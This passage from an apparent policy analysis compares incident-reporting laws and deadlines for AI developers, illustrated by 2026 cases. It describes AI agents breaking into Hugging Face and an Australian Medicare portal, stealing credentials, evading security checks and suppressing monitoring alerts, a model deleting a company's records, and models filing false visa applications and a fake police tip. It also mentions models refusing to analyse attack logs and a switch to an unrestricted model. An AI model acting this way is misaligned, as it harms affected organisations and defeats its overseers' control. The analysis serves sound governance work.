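On October 4, a week before the guidance appeared, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. This seemed to go much further than the guidance. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the task force grew out of an accord under which the largest AI companies had agreed to voluntary controls and audits.

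Anthropic then disclosed the visa applications. The force responded on October 9 with a statement to Axios that AI companies must disclose incidents and remedy them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force presented this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force as saying that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

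The statement had little legal force of its own, because a White House task force ordinarily cannot bind private companies without a statute or an agency regulation made under one. Aydogan notes that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

Officials' statements over the following week support the view that no binding reporting duty took effect on October 9. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the force did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. On October 17, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

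The government has other ways to pressure developers. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both enforce existing laws, so they could presumably act against a developer that stayed silent only if it had broken one. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and one of the task force's leaders, has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate. That threat alone might well lead a company with foreign customers to report incidents.

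At the October 15 meeting, Michael was put in charge of a committee on reporting and response. The White House says the committee will develop ways for laboratories to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". In a jailbreak, a user manipulates a model into ignoring its restrictions. The agencies' guidance would treat the resulting actions as instructed, so Michael's process may cover events that are not control incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sees the two efforts as differing in scope.

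By early November the process was still under development. On November 3, Hoefer described parts of the government as "building the machinery" for reports. The next day Michael promised that the force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would clarify existing duties without adding any. The force has 120 days to complete its work, which gives a deadline of February 1, 2027 if counted from its creation, or February 12 if counted from its first meeting.

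Until the new process is ready, a developer could report a control incident to any of several federal offices. The guidance directs voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA and mandatory cybersecurity reports to CISA. The White House has assigned a Pentagon official to design the new process.

### Four cases under each definition

The visa applications are the clearest control incident among the milder cases. Hoefer argues that the model was supposed to work on a practice form but entered a live government process instead. This depends on an unconfirmed link between the failed practice copy and the visa applications. But the guidance also gives unauthorised "communications or interactions with external parties" as an example, so the applications would probably qualify whatever the technical cause.

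The Philadelphia tip is less clearly a reportable event. Claude Haiku 4.5's general task was to perform example tasks on web pages, and the submission was uninstructed only if that task did not include it. It is reasonable to infer an implicit limit, since no sensible operator would want a test to send invented evidence to the police. SB 53 also fits poorly because its fourth category of incident concerns deception of the developer, and this message could have misled only the police. Haiku may also be too small to count as a frontier model, in which case California encourages a report but does not require one.

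The table shows how each definition would have applied if it had been in force at the time. New York's final law would probably lead to the same results as SB 53.

| Case | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal control incident | White House statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Arguable: only the deception limb could apply, if evading security checks is deception and showed enough added risk | Arguable: probably a serious cybersecurity breach, but the main model was never on the market | Yes | Yes |
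| Claude Opus 4.7 and the real company's database | Probably not: no injury, and damage far below $1 billion | Arguable: depends on how serious the deletion and copying were, and whether the model was already on the market | Probably yes, though the model had been told to attack a company of that name | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not: none of the listed harms occurred | Probably yes | Yes: this case prompted the statement |
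| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | Probably not: the spam filter stopped the tip before it could harm anyone | Arguable: depends on an implicit limit and on whether one form is "significant" | Arguable: clearly unintended behaviour, but hardly a security incident |

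## Reporting windows and when the clock starts

Most deadlines for reporting an incident to an authority fall between a few hours and 15 days, but the starting point can matter more than the length. OpenAI could have counted a 72-hour window for the Hugging Face intrusion from at least four moments. The earliest was June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' misuse of Artifactory. That would have made the report due on June 30, eleven days before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's production systems. The report would have been due on July 14 if the window started with those commands on July 11, on July 22 if it started with the alert of July 19, and on July 23 if it started with the discovery of Hugging Face's credentials on July 20. The earliest and latest due dates are 23 days apart, while cutting the window from 72 hours to 24 would move each date by only two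 days.

### Possible starting points

The simplest rule starts the clock when the event happens. Part 830, the US aircraft accident rule, can do this because an aircraft's crew normally knows at once that something has gone wrong. If an event goes unnoticed, however, the deadline can pass before anyone knows there is something to report.

The first alert is nearly as easy to date, because monitoring software records the time. But alerts are often false alarms, so starting the clock at the first alert would require organisations to report many events that turned out not to be incidents. None of the laws compared below does this.

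In European law, the clock usually starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, but it can be difficult to decide when that happens. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, considers an organisation aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation before the GDPR's 72-hour reporting window starts.

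When the clock starts also depends on whose awareness counts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI employees had known for weeks that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Some employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The US health privacy rules (HIPAA) treat an organisation as aware of a breach once anyone in its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows about it. EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation gives the individual 72 hours to report to the employer, and then gives the employer another 72 hours to report to the authority.

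Under CIRCIA, the US critical infrastructure law, the reporting window starts when an organisation reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected the preliminary analysis needed to form that belief to take hours, not days, and expected technical experts to form it without waiting for executives. Even a quick analysis can run into obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face first tried to study its attack logs with two Anthropic models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model that it could run without those restrictions.

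The shortest reporting window in DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for banks and other financial firms, is four hours and starts when a firm classifies an incident as major. To stop firms from postponing the classification, DORA's detailed rules also require them to report within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. But a firm that classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours still gets four hours from the classification.

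Item 1.05 of Form 8-K starts the clock at the latest point, when a listed company finds that an incident is material. The company then has four business days to disclose it, but must make the finding "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC's explanation of the rule cites a board committee deliberately putting off its meeting as an example of unreasonable delay.

The later the event that starts the clock, the more control the reporting organisation has over the start date. If the clock starts when the organisation decides that an intrusion was material, it can delay the start by taking longer to decide. It has no such control if the clock starts when the intrusion happens.

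### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Starting point | First report | Update | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, Part 830 | The event | Immediately | None fixed | Within 10 days of an accident; for listed incidents, only on request |
| US small drones, section 107.9 | The event | Within 10 days | None fixed | None fixed |
| EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 | Awareness | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation | Preliminary analysis within 30 days, if it identifies a safety risk | In principle within three months |
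| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Promptly, when substantial new information appears | No fixed date; updates continue until the incident is over and mitigated |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Finding of materiality | Four business days | Four business days after missing information becomes available | None fixed |
| GDPR | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | In phases, without undue delay | None fixed |
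| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the 72-hour report |
| DORA | Classification as major, with a limit from awareness | Four hours from classification and normally 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the 72-hour report; for a vulnerability, 14 days after a fix is available |
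| California SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional | None fixed |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Determination that an incident occurred, as the governor's office describes it | 72 hours | None fixed | None fixed |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Every four weeks while unresolved | 60 days after resolution |

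The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets the deadline for a first report by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Allowing less time for a breach or a power failure than for a death seems reasonable, because the breach or failure may still be spreading and an authority can do something about it.

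California's 24-hour report follows similar reasoning. It goes to an authority able to respond, such as the police, while the 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services.

The federal guidance of October 2026 sets no deadline in hours for voluntary reports. It asks for public disclosure "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA. The Super Intelligence Force called for immediate notification in its October 9 statement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. "Immediately" is fairly clear for a pilot whose aircraft has been damaged, but a developer searching old transcripts could take it to mean after the first suspicious line or after an engineer has confirmed what happened.

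### The GDPR window and the digital omnibus

The GDPR window is still 72 hours, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus would extend it to 96. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position includes the 96-hour deadline and limits the reporting duty to breaches likely to create a high risk for individuals (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

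The higher threshold would probably have more effect than the extra day. The extra day would let an organisation that needed 80 hours report on time, while the higher threshold would remove the duty to report moderate-risk breaches to the regulator.

### Staged reports

A staged rule requires a short notice first and a fuller account later. NIS2 has the clearest sequence. The 24-hour early warning need only state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification corrects the warning if necessary and adds an initial assessment of severity and impact. The final report covers the likely root cause and the remedies. The national response team must reply to the early warning, within 24 hours if it can, and offer guidance if the organisation asks.

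Hugging Face's public announcement of July 16 was much like an early warning. It described an autonomous system running thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. If Hugging Face had waited four more days, until it could name the source, it would have delayed a warning that other companies could already use.

A developer's first account may need substantial correction, as Anthropic's July post did. A staged rule should therefore require the developer to mark what changed between versions. SB 53 permits an amended report but does not require one, so a developer that filed an inaccurate report on day 15 could leave it uncorrected without breaching that part of the law.

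### How short should the window be?

A short reporting window helps most when the danger is ongoing. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, through a flaw in the server. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed on September 15 that the flaw still existed, 88 days after the break-in. Anyone else who found it during those months might have used it to do more harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, partly so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment.

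Early reports can also help an authority connect events. By July 16, OpenAI knew that something had taken control of Artifactory, and Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked its servers. Neither company knew that the two incidents were related. An agency that had a report from each, even with few details, might have asked whether there was a connection, though it would have had to notice those two reports among everything else it received that week.

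The main argument against very short windows is the volume of reports they could produce. If each of the roughly 316,000 organisations under CISA's proposed rule reported every unexplained alert within a day, the agency's staff would have little time to read any report carefully. Duplicate reports add to the volume, but some can be avoided. According to National Law Review, CIRCIA has an exception for organisations that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. The EU Council wants each member state to have a single entry point for reports under several laws.

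Reporting can also take people away from containment, particularly in a small company where the engineer replacing stolen passwords is the only person who can describe the attack. Under NIS2's preamble, member states should ensure that reporting does not divert resources from handling the incident. Requiring a notice of a few lines within 24 hours seems compatible with that, but requiring a report on root causes that soon would divert resources, and the report would probably be wrong.

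### Do deadlines make reports faster?

There is little good evidence on how reporting speed changes after a deadline takes effect. Kesari's studies of US notification laws, described earlier, measured consumer complaints, not the days between discovery and report. California's 30-day limit on notifying residents has applied only since January 2026, and CIRCIA's reporting deadline is not yet in effect.

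Comparisons of reporting times before and after a rule takes effect could mislead, because the organisation usually records its own date of awareness. If a 72-hour rule led companies to record that date later, average reporting times would fall without anyone learning of an incident sooner. A better measure would be the time from the incident to the report, where investigators can establish both dates.

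No fixed deadline clearly applied in the 2026 cases. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day of discovery but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. A 72-hour limit from discovery would not have affected the first notification but would have required the second much sooner. Because OpenAI handled both cases, its general attitude to disclosure does not fully explain the difference in timing.

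### Medicare and Philadelphia, worked through

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline of the Medicare case from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament on November 23. The break-in took place early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company started that review in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

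OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time.

The next table applies three reporting windows to this case and to the false police tip in Philadelphia. The windows are only for comparison, since no law clearly imposed any of them on either company. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| Starting point | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: event, June 19 | June 20 | June 22 | July 4 |
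| Medicare: OpenAI's discovery, by August 12 | August 13 | August 15 | August 27 |
| Medicare: notice, September 10 | September 11 | September 13 | September 25 |
| Philadelphia: event, July 18 | July 19 | July 21 | August 2 |
| Philadelphia: Anthropic's discovery, September 28 | September 29 | October 1 | October 13 |
| Philadelphia: notice, October 7 | October 8 | October 10 | October 22 |

As far as the documents show, OpenAI did not know about the break-in until August, so it could have met all of the Medicare deadlines that run from discovery but none of those that run from the event. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have brought its email forward by 26 days, and California's 15-day deadline by two weeks. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was therefore right to complain about the delay in notification, which Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health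 portal* (2026) quotes him as calling deeply disappointing. But that delay accounted for only 29 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. The other 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the break-in.

A window that starts at notice applies to the affected organisation, and its exact starting point also matters. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it about 35 hours later, at 2:12 p.m. on September 11. They began to validate it on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the flaw the next day. A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from the email's arrival would have passed on Sunday morning, before validation began. Counted from confirmation, it would have fallen on September 18. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email, so a report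 to them by either deadline would have come at least slightly sooner.

In the Philadelphia case, a 72-hour window from discovery would have required Anthropic to give notice six days earlier than it did, and a 24-hour window eight days earlier. Anthropic would have met a 15-day window with six days to spare. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic also told the Super Intelligence Force on October 9 about incidents it had found in late September. That was late if the force meant "immediately" literally.

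None of these windows touches the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip, which made up nearly nine-tenths of the total.

### Duties to look

Starting the reporting window when a developer becomes aware of an incident can discourage detection, because a developer that never reads its transcripts may never learn of the incidents it would have to report.

HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". If the breach affects 500 people or more, the organisation must report it to the health department without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of that date. But lawyers can argue for years about what reasonable diligence would have found.

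Other laws require monitoring directly. DORA obliges financial firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, which makes its four-hour window more meaningful. EU aviation rules go further and require airlines to run flight data monitoring programmes for aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms. Airlines routinely search recorded data from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as an overly fast approach, whether or not the crew reported anything.

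AI developers keep comparable records, and large-scale searches of them are evidently possible. After its first search missed the January intrusion, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. In a letter to the company published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called the long failure to detect the earliest of the July cases troubling.

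A rule could require developers to search each test's transcripts within, say, seven days of the run. If the search had found the Philadelphia tip on the seventh day and a 72-hour window had followed, the police would have heard by July 28 instead of October 7. Under the same rule, Services Australia could have heard by June 29, 73 days before OpenAI's email. A fixed interval would also make it much easier to decide when a developer should have known about an incident.

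These dates assume that the search works, and it may not. Looking for signs of internet access is a sensible way to find an agent that should have been offline, but it would be nearly useless for the test that produced the Philadelphia tip, because every run was supposed to visit live web pages. The search would have had to look for something narrower, such as text submitted to an outside site. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block the kinds of behaviour it disclosed in October.

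The federal guidance recommends monitoring the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network, so an agent that evades one monitor may still trigger another. It also suggests placing decoys, called "canaries", outside an agent's permitted area to raise an alarm if the agent touches them. National Law Review's summary adds that models from a different family than the original model should cross-check key facts. Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's transcripts does not meet that recommendation unless someone else checks the results.

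A duty to search for incidents depends on organisations keeping their logs. CISA's proposed rule would require organisations to preserve records of a reported incident for two years, but they have no reason to preserve records of an incident they have not found. An AI rule would need a retention period that starts with the test. It would also need to specify who must act on an alert like OpenAI's June 27 alert.

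## Notice to affected organisations, investors and the public

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it does not require the developer or the office to tell the organisation whose systems an AI agent entered. That organisation has to rely on other notification duties, most of which depend on personal data or an existing relationship.

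### Who must tell whom

Article 34 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell individuals, without undue delay, about a breach that is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller does not have to notify them individually if it had properly encrypted the data or has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead. Because the article only covers notice to individuals, it would not require anyone to tell a company that an agent had copied its source code.

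The GDPR also requires a processor, which handles personal data on a controller's behalf, to tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, however small the risk. Hugging Face is probably a processor for some of the private datasets that customers store with it. If an agent copied personal data from one of them, Hugging Face would have to tell the customer, and the customer would decide whether it had to tell the individuals. Hugging Face could learn of the copying from OpenAI's logs, but the GDPR probably does not oblige OpenAI to hand them over.

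US breach laws also place the first duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. The SEC's Regulation S-P gives financial firms 30 days to tell customers about unauthorised access to their sensitive information, according to *Control 3.4*, a compliance guide.

A British rule comes closer to what AI testing needs because it requires reports to the affected organisations as well as the authority, although those organisations are still the reporting company's customers. It covers critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* rules, such a supplier must give regulators and affected firms any information it reasonably thinks will help them understand the incident. It can send some further details to the regulators alone.

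Contracts can fill some gaps. Participants in a NIST workshop in May saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A contract could require Anthropic and Irregular to tell each other about an open internet connection, but it could not help the company that shared its name with a fictional target, because that company presumably had no agreement with either of them.

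| Duty | Who gives notice | Who receives it | Does it cover a stranger whose system an agent entered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | Individuals at high risk | No, unless the developer is itself the controller, and then only individuals |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor | Controller | No |
| California breach law | Owner of the data, or a business storing it for the owner | Residents, or the owner | No |
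| UK critical third party rules | Designated supplier | Regulators and affected financial firms | No |
| Contract | Whichever party the contract names | The other party | No |
| SB 53 | AI developer | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Federal guidance, practice 8 | Organisation running the agent | Parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited | Yes, but voluntary |

No US or EU law appears to explicitly require an AI developer to tell an unrelated organisation that the developer's agent entered its system. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require companies to notify users of their services or products in some cases, but not other affected organisations. A court might decide that a developer whose agent created a danger had a duty of care to warn about it, but the affected organisation would have to discover the intrusion before it could sue.

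OpenAI is writing a protocol that will specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". OpenAI would presumably also decide when a notice is appropriate.

### When nobody knows whose agent it was

Even a strict duty to notify is of little use until someone links the organisation running the AI system to the one it affected. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not which model the system used or who was running it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, came forward as the source of the attack. The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

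The July 16 notice was useful anyway. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It also explained how a malicious dataset had run code on its servers, so other platforms with similar systems could check theirs. It acknowledged that it was still working out whether the intrusion affected customer data. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach considers this the correct level of certainty for a first notice, which seems right.

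Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It recovered them from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform logs. This was partly luck, since a more careful attacker might have left nothing there to recover.

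Mistakes about who was involved can also harm bystanders. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its account on July 30. It said that the maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's deployment, and that an unknown third party had set up the outside application, labelled CyberGym, that the agents used as a launch point.

That unknown party is also hard to notify. The application ran on Modal's platform, so OpenAI would probably have to ask Modal to pass on a message. Stolen accounts raise a similar problem. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and for a few more accounts in other evaluations. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services but did not say whether anyone would tell the account holders, who may not have known that their credentials were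 exposed. When a developer cannot identify the user, a rule could let it notify the host instead and require the host to forward the notice.

A developer can send a warning before establishing who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before either company knew they were investigating the same intrusion. A duty to notify could sensibly start at that point, when a developer finds that its agent holds someone else's credentials or data.

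### What a useful notice contains

Public accounts of these incidents tend to come late and leave out important details. Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Public accounts included a full root cause in only 24% of the cases, and the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold looked at public disclosures, so some affected organisations may have learned more in private.

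Manifold's list of core details includes system prompts and reasoning settings. Researchers would want those, but they are not much use to an engineer who has to decide which passwords to replace. That engineer needs to know:

- the times of the agent's first and last contact, with the time zone, and the network addresses it used
- every system and account it reached
- every credential it obtained, whether or not it used them
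- what data it copied, changed or deleted, and where the copies went
- anything it left behind, such as new accounts or programs
- who at the developer can answer questions and supply the agent's logs

The Hugging Face intrusion shows why the less obvious items matter. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. A notice that mentioned the copying without saying where the rows went would have left them exposed. Agents also enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network, and replacing passwords might not have removed it. The time zone matters because the Medicare break-in fell on different dates in the United States and Australia.

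The agents' shared message board held credentials from several sources, so a developer that sent the complete log to one affected organisation could expose another's passwords. The developer would have to remove those passwords first, while leaving enough of the log for the recipient to follow what happened.

The recipient also has to believe the notice. An unexpected email claiming that an AI agent has broken into a company's servers looks a lot like a scam. OpenAI's message to Services Australia sat for more than a day in an inbox for tips from the public. A copy sent through the national cybersecurity agency would probably get attention faster.

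### The federal guidance and its critics

Practices 8 to 10 of the October 2026 federal guidance cover communication with affected parties, government and the public, in that order. Besides a warning to the affected party, practice 8 calls for sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders, and lessons with others in the supply chain, including evaluators and infrastructure providers, according to National Law Review. Practice 9 covers legally required and voluntary reports to government. Practice 10, as summarised by The Vanguard USA, calls for organisations to share details with the public where appropriate.

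Practice 8 improves on NIST's general cybersecurity framework in one respect, by including unrelated parties whose servers an agent has entered. The framework's entry on notification, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *RS.CO-02—Internal and external stakeholders are notified of incidents*, covers only affected customers, business partners, law enforcement and regulators.

NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to create channels for receiving reports from affected third parties. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If it found the name before OpenAI's own alert on July 19, a well-known reporting channel might have let it ask OpenAI about the server before that alert.

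Mitiga executive Ariel Parnes argued in TechRadar on December 3 that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Mitiga has a commercial interest, but the complaint is largely fair because the practices mainly explain how an organisation should control, monitor and shut down its own agents. They offer little help to a hospital that finds someone else's agent in its network and needs to identify the developer or obtain its logs.

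A reasonable defence of the guidance is that affected organisations already have general advice on intrusions. For example, a stolen password needs replacing whoever stole it. But that advice helps more with containment than with investigation, because the developer usually holds the most complete record of an agent's actions.

Developers also have a lot of discretion. NIST, NSA and CISA note that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Developers score severity themselves, so a developer could rate an event as minor and not notify anyone.

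Legal privilege could also limit what developers disclose. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address privilege, and recommends that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate so that the findings stay protected. This is sensible advice for a developer that expects a lawsuit, but it gives the developer a reason to withhold the analysis that an affected organisation most needs. A rule could require the developer to hand over timelines and relevant logs while letting it keep its lawyers' conclusions private.

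Some of this may improve. NIST plans to examine what information organisations need to share and report after AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Confidentiality and permitted delay

Publishing every detail of an incident immediately can help the next attacker, so some secrecy is reasonable. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, explains that SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records laws to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports. An affected organisation is unlikely to recognise its own case in the summary, and it cannot get the original report through a records request. The exemption would do less harm if the organisation had a right to see the parts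 of the report about its own systems.

A company that reports a material incident to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K must publicly describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and material impact, but can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It can delay the filing for security reasons only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30 days, and in extraordinary national security cases by up to a further 60. Delaying the filing does not by itself prevent the company from privately warning an affected organisation.

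Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, offers a better model for deciding what to publish and when. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. In 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, began publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while still withholding the technical details. For an AI incident, this model would mean telling the affected organisation immediately, telling the public soon afterwards that something had happened, and publishing the details on a set date.

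The disclosure model needs two changes. First, someone other than the developer should set the publication date. Normally an outside researcher wants to publish, and the deadline puts pressure on the software's maker, but a developer reporting on its own agent would control the details and benefit from delay. Second, the period should start when the affected organisation receives notice. If a 90-day period had started with the Medicare break-in, the details could have come out two days after Services Australia confirmed that the flaw was still open.

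### Naming affected organisations

Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's technical report refers to one service only as Organization 1. There are decent reasons for withholding names. Anthropic based its decision in October on the organisations' requests and the risk of exposing weaknesses in their systems. Naming a company can also damage its reputation even though it did nothing to invite the intrusion, and a company that expects publicity may be slower to cooperate.

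If an affected company stays anonymous, though, its customers cannot check whether their own data was in the database. Outsiders also lose a second account of the event. For example, Philadelphia's police supplied the dates that showed how long Anthropic took to find and report the false tip, and the State Department supplied the number of visa applications. Hugging Face published far more detail in July than OpenAI did, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) draws the same contrast.

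Hugging Face chose to identify itself before OpenAI came forward. Letting affected private companies decide whether to be named seems the best default, provided that the developer gives the company's name confidentially to an authority that can contact the company and check the developer's account. Public agencies have a weaker case for anonymity once they have fixed the vulnerability, because they answer to the public. In either case, people whose personal data an agent took should be told.

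A public notice that withholds an affected organisation's name should still describe the damage. Anthropic's July post did not mention that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted an unnamed company's records. The company could have corrected the public account itself, but only by giving up its anonymity.

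## Protection for those who report and penalties for those who do not

A developer that describes its own failure candidly may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on November 16, relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites the October report on agents suppressing monitoring alerts and a research report from the following month, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Hoefer explains that an account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, helps prevent the next incident but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

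### How NASA's system protects a pilot

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She harms nobody, but she has broken FAA rules. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, sets out what happens if she reports the mistake to NASA:

1. She fills in a form online or on paper. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else can do the same.
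2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can use an identity strip on the form to contact her with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes everything that could identify her or anyone else in the report. If the hazard is urgent, it promptly sends the anonymous version to the FAA and others who need it.
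5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar, it can still find that she broke the rules. She can then produce the strip and ask it to waive the penalty.

The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. And she must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have. *Time to file a NASA report*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, says that before the FAA revised its circular in 2011, the 10 days always ran from the flight.

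A separate FAA regulation, Section 91.25, bars the agency from using these reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA can prove its case without the report, the waiver still spares the pilot a penalty. The waiver has a weaker legal basis, however, because it appears only in the circular, which does not have the force of law.

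Reporters also have to trust the people who read the forms. NASA employs retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots as analysts, but they cannot hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. According to the circular, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA enters fewer than 20% of reports in its database, so what the reports can show statistically is limited.

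Airline employees may have another option, the Aviation Safety Action Program. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a committee from the FAA, the employer and the union reviews each report. If all the members agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter. If they reject it, the reporter could face enforcement.

### Just culture in European law

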